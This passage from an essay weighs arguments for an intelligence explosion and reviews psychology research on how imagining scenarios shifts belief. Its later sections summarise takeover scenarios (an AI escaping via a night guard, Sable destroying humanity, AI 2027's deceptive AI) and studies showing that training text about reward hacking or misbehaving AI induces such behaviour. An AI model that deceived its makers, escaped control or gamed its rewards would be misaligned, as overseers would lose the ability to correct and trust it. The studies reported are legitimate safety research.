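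This is a cautious argument for "when". Prinz (2013) took it to mean that AI++ won't come in the lifetime of anyone alive today, but that goes further than Chalmers did, because "within centuries" sets only a latest date. The argument gives no probability for the next 20 years, and readers have to estimate for themselves the chance behind "unless something prevents it". Someone who gives each of the first three steps an 80% chance of going through without interruption should give the conclusion about 51%.

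The argument depends on each machine being able to design a better one. Chalmers supports this with his proportionality thesis: if one designer is more intelligent than another by some proportion, it will also be better at designing intelligent machines by a matching proportion. How much intelligence grows depends on whether the gains shrink. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 73 generations the machines are more than 1,000 times as intelligent as the first. But if improvements get slightly harder to find, so that each gain is nine tenths of the previous one (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%, and so on), the machines never reach 2.7 times the intelligence of the first.

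In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that good ideas probably get harder to find. Many economists think research is like fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. After adjusting for inflation, each billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level, and the industry kept up with Moore's law only by spending vastly more. Thorstad doesn't think having machines do the research would help, because the easy discoveries would still be gone.

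A single bottleneck can also hold up the whole process. If you can speed up nine tenths of a task without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole task gets only ten times faster. Even a brilliant chip designer has to wait for the mines, factories and power stations that new chips need. Physical limits matter too, since the smallest parts of a chip are only about ten atoms across.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the things engineers know how to increase. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent over that period.

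Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by arguing that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and producing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many people more intelligent than Turing couldn't have designed a computer, so the example seems to be about a talent for design rather than intelligence. Both replies seem right, and one early success can't show that a trend will continue for dozens of generations.

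Thorstad makes similar replies to Bostrom. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that once engineers had copied a human brain in software, they could quickly simplify the copy and make it run faster. Thorstad accepts this but points out that the first improvements to any new technology tend to be quick. Bostrom concedes that such improvements might soon bring smaller returns.

These objections are mainly about speed. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and he doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. He notes that if intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. That is far too slow for an explosion, but it would still bring AI++ within centuries, which is all Chalmers claimed. Chalmers's conclusion would be false only if the gains died away altogether, as they do in the example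 with the shrinking percentages. Thorstad gives reasons to think they might, but doesn't estimate when.

Thorstad also doesn't address Steven's route to superintelligence, in which researchers discover how the brain works and run the same algorithms on better hardware. The danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe requires a machine that can beat our defences. Such a machine may be much less than a thousand times as intelligent as we are. A reader could accept everything Thorstad says, put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 2%, and still reasonably think such a machine is much more likely.

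### What present evidence can show

Surveys of researchers give another kind of support. Thorstad cites one from 2016 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100. These figures are for human-level AI, so applying them to superintelligence requires the later steps of Chalmers's argument. The answers varied somewhat with the wording of the question. Experts can share a mistake, but the answers do show that belief in the antecedent is common outside the circles Newport was describing.

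Newport preferred, as Nordmann recommended, to look at what existing systems can do. In 2025 he wrote that the best coding models seemed to struggle to produce anything more advanced than basic demonstrations. That is now out of date, as is much of what O'Shaughnessy wrote in 2023 about systems that gave bewildering answers to simple questions. Neither author is to blame for this, but a sceptic whose case depends on what machines can't yet do has to recheck it every few months, and should be willing to raise his estimate when they become able to do one of those things.

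This doesn't necessarily prove Newport's opponents right, because he also said that we don't know how to get from current systems to ones that can build new, cutting-edge systems on their own, and better programming is only part of that. Suppose AI can instantly do half of the work involved in AI research. If people take as long as ever over the other half, the research goes twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work, the research goes ten times as fast. The speed-up becomes enormous only when people have almost nothing left to do. This is Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, and it is useful for judging any figure a company gives for how much of its own code or research its models produce. The figure has to cover the whole job, including choosing what to try and waiting for the results. Even then, it measures how much effort goes into research, while Thorstad asked how much researchers still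 discover per unit of effort.

### Where the two sides part

People who disagree about the risk may be disagreeing about the first number, the second, or something else. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find out by analysing 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared. They had language models extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. The models then looked for points where the optimists' reasoning was incompatible with the pessimists'. The study calls a disagreement a root if it would remain after the two sides had settled all the others.

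On existential risk, there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones.

| Kind of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Forecasts made up only about a tenth of what people said, but a quarter of their fundamental disagreements. The two sides rarely disagreed about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capable AI to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems could help us recover from failures. Yampolskiy expects machines to keep improving and modifying themselves, and says there is no second chance after an existential disaster.

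The study also lists the main arguments on each side. A common one among optimists, made by ten guests, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Among pessimists, twelve guests argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no place for humans. A person could accept both claims, because the pessimists are describing what would happen if such a system were built, and the optimists only deny that one will be built soon. The argument would then be about how soon to start preparing.

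These results depend partly on inference, because about three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to infer. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but an argument can accurately summarize what someone said without being their real reason. Podcast guests who work in technology may also disagree about different things than the rest of the public does.

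Koçak and colleagues compare their findings with an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months of structured discussion. That project also found that the experts disagreed about forecasts and causes, and hardly at all about morals. The experts barely moved towards each other during the discussions, even though such disagreements should be the easiest to settle, because evidence bears on them.

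## What imagining a scenario does to belief in it

Supposing that a superintelligence exists may make it easier to believe that one is coming. Nordmann and Newport accused writers of sliding from "if" to "when" in this way. Psychologists have studied a similar effect since the 1970s, using scenarios about elections, floods and cable television. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with Omega or the paperclip maximiser, so applying the results to them takes some guesswork.

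### Picturing an outcome

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than did those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season match, but the two groups' forecasts of the team's record did not differ.

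Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic* that the students knew they were imagining something hypothetical. Carroll also asked some of them to explain how the outcome had come about, but this made no further difference. He concluded that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. He also concluded that picturing an event once makes it come to mind more easily the next time.

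*Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, 1982) found that people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest thought that event more likely to happen to them. In a field experiment, some householders heard about the benefits of cable television, while others were asked to imagine enjoying them. About 20% of those who only heard about the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 47% of those who imagined them. This large difference is weaker evidence about belief than it looks, because imagining an evening of films can make people want cable without changing what they believe.

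Nobody seems to have directly replicated Carroll's experiments or the cable study, but many related experiments had similar results. Derek Koehler reviewed them in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people who explain or imagine a possibility temporarily assume that it is true, and then ask how well it accounts for the evidence. They frame the problem in its terms, read ambiguous evidence in its favour and look for more evidence that supports it, while paying less attention to the alternatives. This makes them more confident in the possibility, and some of the extra confidence remains afterwards. On this account, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it. Decades later, Tešić and Hahn still describe the link between explaining something and believing it as a consistent finding.

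Every thought experiment requires the reader to treat something as true, so Koehler's account ought to worry anyone who uses them, though it applies better to some than to others. A person deciding between one box and two has no reason to look for evidence that Omega exists. But someone who follows the paperclip story and checks at each stage how the machine could have got that far is doing much the same thing as the participants in these experiments. Later research suggests that having people explain a different outcome as well reduces the effect, provided they find that outcome plausible.

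### Picturing it again

People who write about AI risk or read a lot about it go over the same few stories many times. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested whether repeatedly imagining an event changes how plausible it seems. Thirty students each listed 110 people, places and objects they knew (110 of each), and the experimenters combined these at random. A week later, the students had 12.5 seconds per combination to imagine a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral event that might happen within five years, involving, say, a particular cousin, a particular café and a phone. The next day, they imagined half of the events once more and the other half four more times, and rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5.

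| Imagined future event | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The increases for pleasant and unpleasant events were statistically significant, but the increase for neutral events was not. At first the students thought the emotional events less plausible than the neutral ones, but after four rounds they no longer did. They also rated the repeated events as more detailed, although they had been told not to add details. A later brain-imaging study with a similar design, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, found ratings of 2.93 for events that people had imagined often and 2.60 for the rest.

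Half a point on a five-point scale is a modest change, and a plausibility rating isn't a probability. The direction of the change is still uncomfortable for anyone who often thinks about human extinction, which is about as unpleasant as anything a person can imagine.

Repeatedly imagining an event doesn't always strengthen belief that it will happen, though. In *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, 2023), 32 people chose five everyday events that fitted their plans for the coming month and five that didn't. Someone who owned no bicycle and could barely ride one might choose a bike ride as an event that didn't fit. Participants imagined each event three times and rated how strongly they believed it would happen. Their belief didn't change for either kind of event. For the implausible events, the data were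 about seven times more likely if repetition had no effect than if it had one.

In a second experiment, 69 people imagined events they were sure would happen and others they were unsure about. Imagining an event repeatedly raised belief only in the uncertain ones. By the third time, the odds of giving an uncertain event a higher rating were about 1.75 times the odds the first time. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues concluded that people rely on how easily something comes to mind when what they know doesn't settle the question.

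If this carries over to AI, repeated stories should most influence the many people who have no firm opinion about whether anyone will build a superintelligence. Almost everyone is sure that Omega won't turn up, so a philosopher can think about it for thirty years without starting to expect it. But the finding may not carry over, because these participants were judging their own plans, which they know well. Repetition can make general statements more believable even when people know they are false. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who repeatedly saw the claim that the earth is a perfect square still rejected it, but less firmly than at first.

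Repeatedly imagining something can also make it seem less plausible. De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, used almost the same method with past events. Their 30 participants recalled, for example, missing a film because a friend's credit card didn't work, and then imagined that it had worked. With repetition, alternatives in which a bad event turned out better fell in plausibility from 2.89 to 2.59, even though they became easier to imagine and more detailed. The fall was smaller for good events that turned out worse and for neutral ones.

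Imagining a scenario easily and in detail doesn't always make people believe it. De Brigard and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly imagine a different past notice more differences from the real one each time, while people imagining the future have nothing to compare it with. Readers of a story about superintelligence also lack a comparison, unless they find one themselves, for instance by asking how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out.

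### Why an added detail persuades

Take two claims about an imaginary AI. One is that it escapes from its owners' control. The other is that it escapes by persuading a night guard to carry a copy of it out of the building. The second is more vivid, and it answers the obvious question of how a program could get out. But it can't be more probable, just as Linda, in the puzzle that Lieberman discussed, can't be more likely to be an activist bank teller than a bank teller. In general, for any two events *A* and *B*,

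$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A) \le P(A)$$

Adding a detail to a scenario can't make it more probable. If there is a 10% chance that the AI escapes, and a 20% chance that an escape would involve a guard, then there is a 2% chance of an escape that involves a guard.

People's estimates often break this rule. In 1982, the psychologists who devised the puzzle about Linda tested whether 245 students' forecasts followed it. Half of the students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year, and their average answer was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood that year, and their average was 3.1%.

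Experience with forecasting didn't prevent the mistake. At a congress in Istanbul that July, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, answered similar questions. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

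The psychologists thought people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. An analyst who reads about Poland starts by thinking that if the Russians invade, the Americans may well break off relations. That conditional claim may deserve a high probability, but he should then multiply it by the small chance of an invasion, and he doesn't reduce it enough. A reader of the paperclip story can make the same mistake if he starts with how likely disaster would be if someone built the machine, and lets that raise his estimate that someone will build it and disaster will follow.

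Other researchers have reproduced the mistake with Linda many times, though they disagree about how much of it comes from the way people understand the question. The wording does matter. In another of the original experiments, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had a heart attack and were over 55. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. That share fell to 25% when students estimated how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Someone who has just read a detailed story about AI could use this method and ask in how many of 100 possible futures anyone builds such a machine, and in how many of those the rest of the story happens.

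A detail can still give you a good reason to raise an estimate. If the students who judged the chance of a flood had not thought of earthquakes, being reminded of them should raise the estimate for floods of any kind to at least the estimate for floods caused by earthquakes. The error is to leave the general estimate lower than the detailed one.

### Experts and their scenarios

Companies and governments write scenarios to make their planners more open-minded. Philip Tetlock tested whether scenarios have this effect in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of how well 284 experts on politics and economics predicted events. In one set of exercises, specialists judged the likelihood of several possible futures for a country, such as Quebec leaving Canada. They then worked through more detailed scenarios leading to each future and judged the likelihoods again.

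The exercise did make them take more possibilities seriously. But they raised the probability of one future after another without lowering the others enough, so the totals came to more than 100%. Probabilities should add up to 100% when exactly one of the futures has to happen. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance that Canada stays as it is, 40% that Quebec gets more powers but remains, and 30% that Quebec leaves, for a total of 130%. By those numbers, he should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Canada stays as it is, 40 cents for a similar ticket on Quebec getting more powers but remaining, and 30 cents for one on Quebec leaving. He would spend $1.30 and get back $1, whichever future happened.

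Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. The foxes generally made better forecasts, but the scenario exercises misled them more. Hedgehogs can dismiss a scenario that doesn't fit their theory, whereas foxes can see how almost anything might happen. Readers who pride themselves on taking strange ideas seriously may have the same weakness.

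Listing particular cases can also lower an estimate. Sloman and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that people judged a broad category less probable when the question mentioned unusual members of it. If you ask about the chance of dying from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease, people think about those diseases and forget more common causes of death, such as heart disease. Some thought experiments about AI may have the same effect. Someone who hears about the danger of AI mainly through the example of a machine that maximizes paperclips could think the danger less likely than if he had heard no example.

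### Possibilities nobody has pictured

Refusing to imagine scenarios carries a risk too, because people give too little weight to what they have never imagined. The geographer Robert Kates studied how people who manage land near rivers prepare for floods. Kitzmann and Mistele quote his finding that the floods these managers had recently experienced seemed to limit how large a loss they thought worth worrying about. Kates regarded their inability to imagine a flood unlike any before it as a major obstacle to preventing damage.

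Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) measured this kind of neglect in *Fault Trees*. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system, and asked how often each would be the cause. The diagram included a branch for all other problems. Some people saw a version with several major branches missing, so those causes now belonged under "all other problems". That branch should have risen to about 47%, judging by the answers of people who saw the full diagram, but it rose only to about 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

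*Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports a similar effect in mock jurors who read murder cases in which the defendant claimed that his DNA matched the crime scene sample by coincidence. The jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Jurors may convict too readily if they never picture those people, or acquit someone who is guilty if they picture them too vividly.

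Imagining a future tends to make people think it more probable, which is a mistake only if their estimate was already high enough. Good's readers in 1965 had probably never thought about a machine designing a better machine, and if they gave it no chance at all, his story should have raised their estimate. Someone who has read fifty such stories has nothing more to gain from being reminded of the possibility. We can't determine the right estimate from these experiments, but they are a reason to write yours down before reading the story. You can then check afterwards whether you learned of a new possibility or only became more used to one you already knew about.

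### Readers who don't accept what the author stipulates

Some readers do the opposite and never accept the premise, even for the sake of argument. The best evidence comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine. Nozick asked whether you would plug into a machine for life if it gave you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, believing they were real. Most people say no, and philosophers have often concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

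Felipe De Brigard, who later led the study about imagined pasts, reversed the story in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He told students that they were already in such a machine by mistake, and asked whether they wanted to leave. If reality mattered to them as much as the usual answer suggests, nearly everyone should have left. When the story said nothing about their life outside, 46% chose to stay. When it said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% stayed. When it said they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, only half chose to leave. De Brigard thought that people's preference for the life they already have explains much of how they answer both versions.

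In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers gave students a version of Nozick's story and looked at the reasons for their choices. 84% refused to plug in, but some of their explanations contradicted the story. For instance, they worried that the machine might break down, although they were supposed to assume that it worked. Opinion was much more evenly divided when Weijers asked them to choose on behalf of a stranger who had already spent part of his life in a machine. Other researchers have since confirmed that most people refuse Nozick's original offer, but it is unclear whether they are thinking about the machine he described.

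Doubt about a story can also make people's moral judgements stick more closely to rules. *When Skeptical, Stick With the Norm* (Körner, Joffe and Deutsch, 2019) compared moral dilemmas that differed in plausibility, and found that people were less willing to break a moral rule for the sake of a better outcome when the dilemma was implausible. This fits Lieberman's suspicion that someone who refuses to push a man off a footbridge doesn't really believe the push would stop the trolley. If Lieberman is right, an author who counts people's answers to a far-fetched case will tend to overestimate how attached they are to moral rules.

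Newcomb's problem has done fairly well in a test of this kind. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran a version of it for *Thinking Through Uncertainty* (1992). After students had played a series of games for points that were worth money, the experimenters offered 40 of them a bonus. They could take two boxes or only the second. The first held 20 points. The second held 250 if a computer program that had supposedly analysed their earlier choices had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The students were told that the program had been right about 85% of people. At that accuracy, by evidential reasoning, taking one box is worth 212.5 points on average and taking both is worth 57.5. In the experiment, 65% took one box.

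Most participants acted as if the prediction could be trusted, even though it came from only a computer program. Some who took both boxes may have done so because they didn't believe the experimenters.

The earlier games in the same study, which were prisoner's dilemmas against another student, make it harder to say what the one-boxers were thinking. The cooperation rate was 3% when players learned that the other student had defected, 16% when they learned that the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know, although defecting always paid better. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people who are still uncertain sometimes act as though their choice could influence the outcome, even if they would deny believing this. Other laboratories have found the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, though it is usually weaker. Far fewer studies have followed up the Newcomb experiment.

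### Fiction as evidence

In 2007, a year before he published his own story about Omega, Yudkowsky warned readers about the effect of stories in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that discussions of AI kept starting from films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. The people who brought up these films argued as if the events on screen were historical examples that others had to explain away, even though they didn't think the films were prophecies.

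He objects that a screenwriter chooses events because they make a good film, not by sampling from possible futures, so their appearance in the film is no evidence that they will happen. A storyteller also has to show one outcome, whereas a forecaster can say she doesn't know, or give one outcome a 20% chance and another 80%. The story therefore leaves out all the uncertainty, and its added details make it more convincing when they should make it less so.

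The warning applies to stories that accompany a forecast, including some of Yudkowsky's. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a long story about an AI called Sable that escapes and destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers not to take the specific events as a prediction, and they argue separately for their conclusion. By Yudkowsky's own standard, a reader who finds the book persuasive should check whether the argument would still persuade her without the story.

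### A scenario whose authors graded it

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is a much more detailed scenario and is meant more literally. It describes, at first almost month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research until it has a superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, people slow down in time and keep control of the AI, although a small group ends up with enormous power.

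The whole story is very unlikely to happen exactly as written, as is any account with so many dates and events, and its authors never claimed otherwise. They thought writing out a concrete future would expose gaps that a general discussion hides. An author who has to say what happens in a particular month must decide whether there are enough chips and what the government knows by then. Readers who disagree can point to the month where they think the story goes wrong. The drawback, as the flood experiment would lead us to expect, is that each of those decisions also makes the story easier to picture.

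Detail also lets people check a scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's speed on the things they could measure. At that speed, changes that take two years in the scenario would take about three. They judged that most of their other predictions for the year were on track.

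Authors who grade their own work have some freedom in deciding what counts as on track, so an outsider's grade would be worth more. But few scenario writers publish any grade, and in this one the authors concluded that their story had run too fast. The larger problem is that the predictions for 2025 were the least controversial part of the scenario. Someone who expected AI to improve steadily and never escape human control could have made many of the same ones. Their accuracy is evidence about the pace of progress, but much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would deceive its makers, which is the difference between the two endings.

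### What the stories do to the public

Critics such as O'Sullivan think that talk of superintelligence distracts from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that, depending on their group, described AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a cause of present problems such as bias and misinformation, or a source of benefits.

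In three experiments, headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. People worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read. A chance result is less likely across three experiments, but no independent team has repeated them yet.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry and superintelligence uses it up. It doesn't address O'Shaughnessy's concern, which was about how officials use their limited time. A minister who cares about two problems may still have time for only one bill. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also very different from years of films and podcasts.

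Hoes and Gilardi measured concern after people read headlines that directly claimed AI may be dangerous, which is about as close as anyone has come to testing the thought experiments themselves. No study seems to have given one group the paperclip story as an explicit supposition and another group something unrelated, then asked both how likely it is that anyone will build a superintelligence. This experiment would be easy to run, and a third group could read the story and then write down why it might never happen, to test whether that remedy works here as it does for other imagined events.

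### What the stories do to the machines

Language models learn from text that includes decades of stories about machines that turn on their makers, so some researchers have asked whether writing about dangerous AI could help produce it. They can train models on different collections of text and compare the results, which is a much more direct way to study the question than psychologists have with readers.

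In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic generated two sets of documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, such as rewriting the test that a program is supposed to pass. The documents contained no worked examples. One set claimed that Anthropic's model Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other claimed that it never does. Models trained further on the first set became more likely to hack their rewards, and those trained on the second became less likely to. Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the most serious behaviour, but smaller differences sometimes remained.

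For *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch, varying how much of the training text described AI systems behaving badly or well. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers then gave them situations in which an AI had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one. Models trained on more text about AI behaving badly chose the harmful action more often, while adding text about AI behaving well cut the share of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful and safe reduced these differences but did not remove them.

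Both studies found that descriptions of how AI behaves can change how a model behaves, even if they contain no instructions. They don't establish how much this matters for the largest models, which go through far more safety training. Both also used large amounts of text that the researchers had made for the purpose, so they don't show what effect a few famous thought experiments have among trillions of words about everything else. Finding that out would require training two models that differ only in whether their training text mentions thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser.

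The better result in *Alignment Pretraining* came from adding text, which suggests that writers needn't stop describing machines that go wrong. If such stories prove harmful, developers can keep them out of the training data or add many more in which the machine behaves well. People's reading can't be filtered this way, but the experiments on imagination suggest that people would also benefit from a second story with a different ending.
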